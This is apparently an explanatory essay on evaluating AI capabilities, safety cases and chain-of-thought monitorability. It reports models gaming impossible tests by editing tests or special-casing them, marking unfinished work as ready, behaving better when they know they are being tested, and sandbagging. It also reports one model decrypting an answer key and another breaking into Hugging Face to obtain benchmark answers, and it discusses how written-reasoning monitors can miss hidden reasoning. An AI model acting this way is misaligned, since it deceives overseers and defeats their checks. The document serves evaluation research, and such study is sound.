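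A model may also fail because it doesn't try. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model, a small Python package with 258 errors to fix. The model started a real repair in 1 of 100 runs when the prompt promised credit only for a complete repair, and in 41 of 100 when the prompt promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed. None of these runs finished the job, so we don't know whether the model could. But the 1-in-100 result was clearly a poor measure of how much it could repair.

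A score is therefore a *floor* on capability. If capability means the best result that any permitted set-up would get from the model, then

capability = max over set-ups E of score(E) ≥ score(E₀)

where E₀ is the set-up the testers used. A better prompt can raise the known floor, but a failed attempt can't lower it. Even a long run of failures leaves some room. A model that succeeds 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. And if it succeeds in only 10% of independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That is good enough for a user who can tell which attempt worked.

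The minimum a task requires is the least a model needs to get accepted answers by any route. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the answer key. The correct answers it got this way are evidence of an impressive ability, but not of the ability to do web research.

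What a model can do when pushed also differs from its default behaviour, which is measured by how often it does something under ordinary conditions. If a model never does something in a thousand ordinary conversations, that is good evidence about its default behaviour but weak evidence about its capability. If experts get it to do the same thing once after a week of effort, that shows that the model can do it but reveals little about ordinary use.

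### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Even a nearly perfect score can reveal little about a model's mechanism. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws are sufficient for this task, since the researchers used them to generate the data. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models doesn't settle whether the transformer uses Newton's laws, because the theorem concerns agents that can achieve many different goals.

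Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on small amounts of data for related tasks and looked at how it extrapolated. A network that already computes gravitational forces should need few examples to output them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces on planets in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search gave a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search gave Newton's law every time.

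The force test has a weakness because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. A network given only positions could therefore compute accelerations exactly as Newton's laws prescribe and still get the force wrong when the mass changes. The comparison model had the masses, which gave it an unfair advantage. The missing masses probably explain less of the failure within our own solar system, where the transformer had examples of the true forces. More generally, failing to bring out a mechanism by fine-tuning doesn't show that the mechanism is absent, and the transformer could have contained forces in a form that the fine-tuning didn't use.

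Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one, so the networks seem to have kept roughly what they needed to predict legal moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the mechanism can depend on how many past positions a network receives. The paper first traced part of the original failure to how positions were fed to the transformer. Each small interval of distance was a separate token, so the transformer had to learn from data which positions were close together, which it did only roughly. The paper then compared networks that received different numbers of past positions, using ordinary coordinates as input and adding some noise during training.

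There are at least two ways to predict an orbit. Newton's method computes the force at the present position and works out the next step, while Kepler's fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. In networks given two positions, probes could recover the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and measurements of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In networks given 100 positions, the pattern reversed. These networks also predicted better, so choosing the model with the highest score would have meant choosing one that looked less like Newton's method.

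This suggests that there are two mechanisms, but the gap between 0.9 and 0.999 is fairly small, and the probes don't show which quantities the networks use. To confirm the result, someone would have to change a network's internal representation of the force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Testers can sometimes design a task that a model cannot pass by the intended route. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with programming problems, where a model reads a description of what a program should do and writes code that has to pass a set of tests. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the description. In a *one-off* task, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require the program to report that 7 is not a prime number. In a *conflicting* task, two tests require different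 answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass counts as cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer to match.

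Newer models still do this. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three of Anthropic's models on the LiveCodeBench version, with tools and three submissions per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes were on one-off tasks, and each time the model had written a special case for the faulty test.

These rates depend on the tests being impossible for the intended reason. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the changed test files were broken, for example by failing to compile. Calling a model a cheat for repairing such a file would be harsh. Ordinary tests can have the opposite problem. Among 202 supposedly honest passes, Ghosh found three in which the original test already contradicted the description and the model had written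 its code to match the test.

A pass on an impossible task shows that the model can pass without an honest solution and does so under these conditions, but not that its ordinary passes are cheats. Sonnet 5.5 also passed 29 of 30 unchanged tasks, which do have honest solutions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a model will fabricate a solution when none exists and whether it will take a shortcut when an honest one is available. It describes the first as a measure of capability and the second as a measure of propensity, or what a model tends to do.

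Impossible tasks measure both a model's ability to cheat and how often it does. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt and on 1% with the strictest prompt. So it can cheat on at least 92% of these tasks, even though it rarely does under the strictest prompt. Similarly, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks under Ghosh's standard prompt. It cheated on 8 when he added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when he added "This session is recorded", and on 1 when he told it not to write special cases for tests. Its success rate on the unchanged tasks stayed the same.

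When a task can be solved honestly, a score alone can't show whether a model did so. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models difficult repairs from large open-source projects, in an environment that contained no copy of the solution. Records of their actions show that nearly every model looked for an existing fix at some point, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui counts remembering the fix from training as honest work. That is reasonable for a study of cheating, but a study of how models solve problems would also need to separate remembering a solution from working one out.

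### Telling explanations apart by changing the conditions

Passing an impossible task shows that a model cheated, but not why. The model might have a crude habit of making tests pass, it might misunderstand what the user wants, or it might cheat when it expects nobody to check. Any of these would explain the pass. A 2026 investigation distinguished between these explanations by changing the conditions and checking whether the behaviour changed.

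In one task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. If it failed, it was supposed to leave its work marked as a draft. The automatic check on speed and appearance was temporarily off. In one run, the model met the time limit by drawing the charts incorrectly and marked the work as ready. The researchers reran the model many times from a point shortly before that decision. When they inserted a notice that the check was on again, the cheating disappeared. A notice that the check was still off made little difference, so the content of the message mattered more than the interruption, and the cheating was not a blind habit. The experiment shows that expecting no check can cause this cheating, but it doesn't show how often that happens. When the model started the task from the beginning, it cheated this way in only 2 of 77 runs.

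The same model also marked unfinished work as ready in another run, where its timing measurements were unreliable. Its written reasoning contained rough estimates that came out just under the limit. The notice that the check was on again did not help this time. The model marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 runs without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. Someone who saw only that both runs ended with the same false claim of success would probably have given them the same explanation.

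The researchers made other changes to test other explanations. In a task with a faulty test for prime numbers, DeepSeek v4 Pro was more than ten times as likely to write in the wrong answer when one failed test meant no credit as when it could get partial credit. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working after a notice that the project was over and needed no further work, which is hard to explain as an attempt to follow instructions. DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes wrote that it wanted to pass just before cheating. To check whether these statements explained the cheating, the researchers replaced them with alternatives. The cheating rate fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero.

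In his tasks, Ghosh found little support for the idea that models cheat after honest attempts have failed. In 16 of 55 cases, the model wrote the special case before running any test, and the number of earlier failures did not distinguish runs with cheating from other runs. In Gui's harder tasks, however, models usually began with an honest attempt and searched for the answer once they were stuck. An explanation of cheating on one kind of task may therefore not apply to another.

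These experiments also assume that a model behaves the same way when it knows it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. In one environment, this cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a low rate in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a standard benchmark task that had exploitable flaws. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audits of the related Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, reviewers with interpretability tools judged that awareness of the test had shaped one of the model's choices. Anthropic said little about how the choices changed, so readers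 can't tell whether the audits made the model look better than it is.

### Prompting, tools and fine-tuning

*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give. Testers do this to raise the lower bound they can place on its capability, and each method changes what a success shows.

With *prompting*, testers give clearer instructions, add worked examples or ask the model to write out its steps. The weights stay the same, so a success shows what this model can do with that prompt. But the prompt may contain part of the solution. If it tells the model to use only the last digits, a perfect score on a parity test shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that it would have found the rule without being told.

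*Tools* include a calculator, a web search, or a program that lets the model run its code and try again. When a model uses tools, its success reflects the model and the tools together. That is usually the right thing to measure for judging what a product can do, but a test that allows a calculator can't show whether the model does arithmetic internally.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model on demonstrations of correct work. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This needs no demonstrations, but the scores must vary. If every attempt gets zero, training has nothing to reinforce, so a model that always avoided succeeding could keep its ability hidden.

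### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

When elicitation fails, testers normally can't tell whether the method was too weak or the model lacked the ability. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2024 paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by testing elicitation on abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the full performance without the password. Since the models had the ability, a failure to recover it would mean that the method was too weak.

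A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a model's hidden ability completely. Fine-tuning on one kind of task also unlocked abilities on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, using only scores, often worked too. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning is effective on current models but may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which could happen if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it.

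In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they tested models trained with circuit breaking, which moves a model's internal activations away from their usual values when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden performance of both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. A tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that these models couldn't write the code.

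In a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team try to identify the underperforming ones. The second team could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on behaviour failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement after training is weak evidence that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

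All of these studies hid the ability through additional training, which may be easier to undo than whatever keeps an ability from showing in an ordinary model. Their success rates measure how well each method recovers abilities hidden this way. A method that recovers all of them could still miss an ability that an ordinary model has but doesn't show, which matters for any safety argument that relies on a model failing an evaluation.

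### Brought out or taught?

Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability before they recovered it, but they don't know this about an ordinary model. If fine-tuning on ten programming problems raises an ordinary model's score on new ones from 5% to 80%, the model may already have been able to solve them and only needed to learn the expected format, or it may have learned something about solving them from the examples.

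The number of examples is one clue to whether they taught the model a skill or drew out one it already had. Ten example solutions contain very little of what a person must learn in order to program, so if a model can program after seeing them, most of the skill probably came from earlier training. Plotting the score against the number of examples also helps. A sharp rise after one or two examples, followed by a plateau, suggests that they mainly showed the model what to do, while a steady rise over thousands suggests that they taught it the skill. But two or three examples may be enough to teach a capable model a simple new rule, such as an invented code that shifts every letter three places.

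If fine-tuning improves a model on problems unlike the training examples, that is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability than if it improves only on near copies, where it may have memorised a pattern. Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning unlocked abilities in areas the demonstrations did not cover, and it's hard to see how the demonstrations could have taught them.

The most direct control is to give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that lacks the skill. If both models improve equally, the fine-tuning examples could account for all of the improvement. If only the model being tested improves, it must have started with something the other lacked. For a password-locked model, the obvious comparison is the weaker model it imitates.

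Vafa and colleagues ran a version of this control, fine-tuning networks with random initial weights alongside the trained ones. One of their measures was how consistently a network treated two series of moves that lead to the same state, where 1 is perfect. On the simple task of tracking a position along a line, the trained transformer scored 0.48 and the randomly initialised one 0.27, so the earlier training had helped. On Othello the scores were 0.70 and 0.71. Without the comparison, someone could have taken the 0.70 as a sign that the trained network already represented the board. For a language model, however, random weights are a fairly weak comparison, because a network that starts from them also lacks basic abilities such as reading the question. A better comparison would be a model with similar general training but little exposure to the skill.

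Fine-tuning may also partly reveal a skill and partly teach it. For example, a model might already be able to use a programming language and a useful algorithm, but never combine them until it is fine-tuned on examples that do. If ten examples are enough to make a model dangerous, and anyone can fine-tune it, the danger is much the same whether the examples revealed the skill or completed it. The difference matters much more for a claim about the original model, which has different weights and may never have used the skill.

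### Why the least elicitation that works does not describe ordinary use

Testers may also look for the smallest intervention that brings out an ability, such as the shortest prompt or the fewest examples. This gives an upper limit on how much intervention the ability requires. It does not show that ordinary use involves about that much, or that the model normally works in the way the intervention suggests.

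The password-locked models show that a small intervention can have a large effect and still be very rare in practice. Eliciting their stronger performance takes as little as one password, but a user who doesn't know it could have thousands of conversations and see only the weaker performance.

A model can also do more in ordinary use than in a minimal test. Testers might find that one worked example is enough for it to solve a problem, while actual users supply long documents, several tools and dozens of attempts. In Ghosh's experiments, asking for a final report was enough to make the models disclose all 55 of their special cases. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 in the text they wrote while working. So they could identify what they had done, but left it out by default.

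The smallest prompt that gets a model to succeed at a task can mislead testers about how the model normally does it. A model that correctly answers every question about whether a sum is odd or even when told to look only at the last digits may still compute the full sum without that instruction. Testers have to sample the prompts, tools and numbers of attempts found in real use to learn how often a model uses an ability in practice. They also have to intervene on the model's activations on those samples to learn which steps it takes.

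## Safety cases that rest on what a harm requires

Developers also use claims about what a task requires to argue that a model is safe to release. They may make this argument in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers now also write them for railways, aircraft and offshore platforms.

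In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument. An *inability argument* is that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that it could not do so given the safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the harm but reliably won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

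The inability argument is the simplest of these. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

### The inability argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm H requires ability C.
2. The model lacks C.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause H.

This argument is valid, and it is the necessity inference in reverse. If every system that can cause H has C, then a system without C can't cause H. Developers test the second premise, that the model lacks C, by running evaluations, which are imperfect because a score shows only the minimum a model can do. But no evaluation of the model can establish the first premise, because it is about every possible way of causing the harm.

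Suppose the harm is the theft of a company's customer records. A security team imagines an attacker who finds a flaw in the company's server, writes a program to exploit it and copies the database. The team tests a model, finds that it is hopeless at spotting software flaws, and concludes that it can't help anyone steal the records. But there are other ways to get them:

| Route | Abilities it uses |
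|---|---|
| Break into the server | Finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it |
| Trick an employee into sending the records | Writing a convincing message |
| Find a backup that someone left unprotected | Searching the web |

Let each route Rᵢ be the set of abilities it uses, and let A be the set of abilities available to the attacker. Then the attacker can cause H exactly when

Rᵢ ⊆ A for at least one i

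An ability is required for H only if it belongs to every Rᵢ, and in this table no ability does. The team could still make a sound inability argument, but it would have to find a missing ability on each route. The model would have to be bad at searching the web and at writing convincing messages, as well as at finding or exploiting flaws. The abilities in A also include those of the model's user. If the user is good at finding flaws and only needs help writing the program, the model's weakness at finding flaws doesn't matter.

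Evaluators can mistake one route to a harm for the only route. They can't test for "theft of records" in general, so they ask an expert for a concrete scenario, divide it into steps, and write a test for each. If the model fails one of the tests, they then describe the failed step as an ability that the harm requires. The earlier stages are reasonable, but this last one is a mistake, because the scenario showed only that a certain set of abilities would be sufficient.

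Models sometimes complete a task in a way that nobody anticipated. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answer key to a test of web research, and few people would have listed decryption among the abilities required to pass.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a whole system, whose main claim is that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The sketch divides this claim into several capability "red lines", with evidence that the system does not cross any of them. It comes with a warning that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound. The argument works only if every route to serious harm crosses at least one of the lines.

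### A published template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues worked out an inability argument in much more detail. They wrote a template that a developer could fill in to argue that a model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two. It also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

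These safety cases rely mainly on two kinds of argument. *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, such as splitting cyber risk into a list of scenarios and arguing that each is acceptable, and it fails if the list leaves something out. *Substitution* replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. For example, "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" might become "the model fails this set of tests", which doesn't support the original claim if the tests don't represent the real activity. Goemans and colleagues attach a side-claim to each argument to make these assumptions explicit.

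The template first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and it defines a novel attack as any that doesn't resemble a known one, so the two categories cover every attack. The inability argument covers only conventional attacks. The developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues give two defeaters: the harm might occur faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

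The next step is to list scenarios, called *risk models*, that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The safety case must establish that the model cannot raise this person's skill to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher.

Goemans and colleagues say developers should test at least the "easiest" scenarios, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in other scenarios.

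That inference assumes that abilities come in a fixed order, so that anyone who lacks the easy ones also lacks the hard ones. Morgan's evolutionary argument for his canon needed a similar assumption about animals. The assumption is fair for people, who mostly learn security by starting with the basics, but weaker for language models, which learn from text that may cover an advanced technique better than a routine one. The easiest scenario for a person may therefore not be the easiest for a model. The developer can also choose only among scenarios that someone has thought of, and Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some methods of attack secret.

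A later incident shows how a list of risk models can leave out a whole category of threat. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face in 2026 to get the answers to a benchmark test. No human attacker was involved, but every risk model in the template starts with a human attacker whom the AI system helps. Goemans and colleagues had recognised this gap. They described threats from AI systems acting on their own as speculative at the time and suggested extending the framework to cover them.

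Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use *proxy tasks*, which are feasible to run and whose results should predict the real ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. It has two sets of challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.

According to the template, the proxy tasks are adequate if a model's failure to beat the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the scenario is of no concern. This can mean failing one suite or failing both. An attacker can look up a published vulnerability instead of finding a new one, or sell a new vulnerability without exploiting it. Failing one suite therefore rules out only some of the routes, and failing both is much better evidence that the scenario is of no concern.

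Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the real ability. An inability argument needs something more specific, which is that a system able to carry out the attack would rarely fail the proxy. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. Suppose also that models without it fail the proxy 95% of the time and models with it fail 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

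0.3 × 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

But if half of the capable models would fail the proxy test because they would carry out a real attack by a route it doesn't include, the same calculation gives 18%. The proxy and the test result are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many capable models use the tested route.

A score also needs a threshold that separates harmless from dangerous performance. The template sets this threshold by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search. Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers, so the baseline can be wrong. Evaluators may also have a commercial incentive to choose challenges that the model does badly on, and abilities may combine in ways that separate scores don't reflect.

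Finally, evaluators measure the model's performance in several set-ups, including one where people try to complete the challenges by chatting with the model and one where the model works as an agent with tools. The agent set-up matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent, and it might do much better than a person asking questions. The developer then has to argue that the scores don't understate what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons they might, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. They recommend fine-tuning as a check on both, but note that a government might have better training examples than the evaluators do.

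A different list has to be complete at each stage:

| What the list contains | Support in the template for its being complete |
|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | True by definition |
| Risk models | Outside experts and earlier research |
| Aspects of the proxy tasks that could be inadequate | None, left as an assumption |
| Ways of using the model | Expert opinion and existing practice |
| Reasons why a score could be too low | None, left as an assumption |

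The premise that the harm requires the tested ability is therefore spread over these lists instead of being stated as a single claim that someone could check, and two of the lists have no support. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that dealing with uncertainty about completeness is "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

### How far experts and margins can help

A defender of inability arguments can reply that a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable, not that harm is impossible, so an overlooked route matters only if it is reasonably likely to work. Conventional cyberattacks also have a long history, so experts know the common methods, and an easy, effective method missing from their list would probably have turned up by now. This reply is good for attacks by people but weaker for routes that became practical only because of AI, since past attacks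 give little evidence about those.

Some requirements can also be proved. If a file is encrypted with a random 128-bit key, there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Anyone who tries to guess the key has at most a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding it in a trillion attempts. Like the lower bound on sorting, this limit holds for every method of guessing, including those nobody has thought of. But it applies only to guessing, and an attacker who finds the key in an employee's email doesn't need to guess. Requirements about information or physical access are generally easier to establish than requirements about skill, because there are usually many ways to make up for a missing skill.

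Developers can also add a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it passes 60% of the challenges, and the developer won't release any model that passes more than 40%. If a model passes 38% and someone later finds a prompt that adds 15 percentage points, it reaches 53%, still below the dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason, especially where attackers may have better tools or data than the evaluators.

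A margin protects against errors in measuring the ability, but not against leaving a route to the harm off the list. In the customer records example, the model could score zero at finding software flaws, which is the largest possible margin, and still write a message that fools an employee.

Margins help indirectly when a model is weak at everything. GPT-2 small has trouble staying on topic for a few paragraphs, so we can be confident that it won't help much with a cyberattack, even if we haven't listed the possible routes to one. The inability argument is strongest for such models because it hardly depends on which abilities the harm requires. As models improve, they lack fewer abilities, and the argument depends more on whether the harm requires the ones they still lack.

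Anthropic's decisions about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are an example. Its safety policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had concluded from its tests that earlier models were not capable enough to do this. It could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. It still used inability arguments to conclude that Opus 4 did not reach the next, more demanding threshold and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not reach the first.

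The last safeguard is to state how much doubt remains. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead. Suppose a case depends on six claims and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If they aren't independent, it could be as low as 70%. Even with independent doubts, there is about a 26% chance that the argument for safety has a false premise, though the model might still be safe in that case. This chance of error would be easy to miss in a document where every claim looks well supported.

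Probabilities are only useful if someone can estimate them, and it is hard to estimate the chance that a list of attacks leaves out an important one. But when the claim is written down, critics at least know exactly what they would have to find to refute it. Goemans and colleagues defend their template in a similar way. They say it does not guarantee safety but makes the reasoning behind current evaluations explicit enough to dispute.

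### The premise that hard tasks require written reasoning

A second argument of this kind concerns *written reasoning* (chain of thought), the text many language models produce before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that this text gives people an unusual opportunity to see what a model is thinking, partly because transformers have to use it as working memory when a task is hard enough. Because this opportunity may be fragile, they recommended relying on it only alongside other safety methods.

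OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". Monitorability is roughly how well people or other programs can tell what a model is doing. The paper says OpenAI has so far relied partly on models' written reasoning for this.

The safety argument is that a complicated harmful plan would have to show up in this text. It runs together three different claims:

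- *The task needs some steps.* This is a claim about the task and the kind of system that does it.
- *The model needs written steps.* This is a claim about one model, which can't fit all the steps into its layers before it starts writing.
- *The model uses the steps it wrote.* This is a claim about what happens when the model actually does the task.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a model can still take many unwritten steps within the limits of a single pass. The second claim also has to be checked separately for each model, since a larger model may not need to write out steps that a smaller one does.

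The third claim doesn't follow from the first two either. If a model gets a task right only when it writes first, the writing must help, but perhaps not in the way a reader would think. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks that the models could do with rows of meaningless dots before the answer, but not when they had to answer immediately. The dots gave the models more computation, but a reader would have learned nothing from them.

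The three claims need different evidence. For the first, one can study the task. For the second, one can stop the model from writing and see which tasks it still gets right. For the third, one has to change what the model wrote and see whether the answer changes.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example of a model whose explanation doesn't match its mechanism. The researchers used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths rather than the schoolbook method of carrying. One path estimated the sum at around 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95.

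When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That procedure would be enough for the task, and most people write the same thing when they explain a sum, so the model probably learned the explanation from human text. It learned to do the addition separately, by being trained to predict the right answer.

This example is only indirect evidence about whether written reasoning is reliable, though it is sometimes cited to show that it isn't. The model gave its answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps. The example does show that a model can correctly and fluently describe a method it didn't use, so a plausible description is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

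Lindsey and colleagues also found reasoning that the model hadn't written down. They asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". To produce a rhyme, a model only needs to choose a suitable word at the end of the second line, and the researchers initially expected this. But the features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. Making the same change anywhere else in the line had no effect.

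The minimality inference clearly fails here, because the model planned ahead even though the task didn't require it. This also means that at least a little planning can happen without any readable text.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. The experiments on the original model show that it planned in particular cases, but not how often it plans.

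### Does a model use the steps it wrote?

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for addition in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, to add two three-digit numbers in steps. To add 111 and 435, for example, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546, then gives the answer. The researchers chose this task because the model may be able to do it without writing anything, so it is unclear whether the model uses the steps when it does write them.

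They prepared 256 of these written solutions in a standard format and changed one number at a time. For example, if they changed the 511 in the second sum to 611, a model using that number should continue with 641. If it still wrote 541, the changed number hadn't determined its output. On average, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time.

The most surprising result came at the end, where the model only had to copy the finished sum. It copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half the cases, the model had settled on its answer independently of the written steps. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the question and the earlier steps were still in the text and the model could have worked out the sum again from those.

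They then let the model continue freely after the change and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an odd extra step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

The last two rows, nearly a quarter of the runs, look like attempts to justify an answer the model already had. For example, after an altered step in 252 + 175, the model wrote that this was 252 + 500 − 325, which is correct but an unlikely way to add the two numbers. The first row is harder to interpret because the model may have detected either that the arithmetic was wrong or that the step didn't lead to the answer it was going to give.

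These figures measure what the model does after someone has altered its reasoning, and it may behave differently when its reasoning is left intact. Kang and colleagues found signs that it does. The model followed a changed number more often when they changed the number's activations in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, than when they changed the text. A change to the text passes through the early layers, where the model may detect the error and stop relying on that number. The model also followed the changed number more often when the researchers kept it from redirecting its attention by forcing it to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs.

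The problem resembles the one posed by GPT-2's backup heads, which took over only after researchers removed the main ones. Both mechanisms gave the same answer in GPT-2, but the switch here affects whether the written steps faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The 39.3% figure may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on its text in ordinary use.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the written steps partly cause the answer and partly justify it. This applies to easy sums, and a model might depend much more on its text for a problem it can't do without writing. For safety cases, the useful result is that reading the steps can't show whether the model needed them, because it didn't always need them even though they were correct, relevant and in a sensible order.

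### The need for written steps is shrinking

The claim that a model needs written steps is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers tell the model to answer without writing out any steps and see how hard a problem it can still solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has done this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would probably need to solve it.

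OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model takes. They come from mathematics, and a model's limit may be very different on other kinds of task.

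Even so, this is a large change in a premise that people had treated as a fact about hard tasks. A safety argument that assumed a half-hour problem requires written working would have been consistent with every earlier result, but it would be wrong about Astra. A model can now do more of the work on the same problems in its layers.

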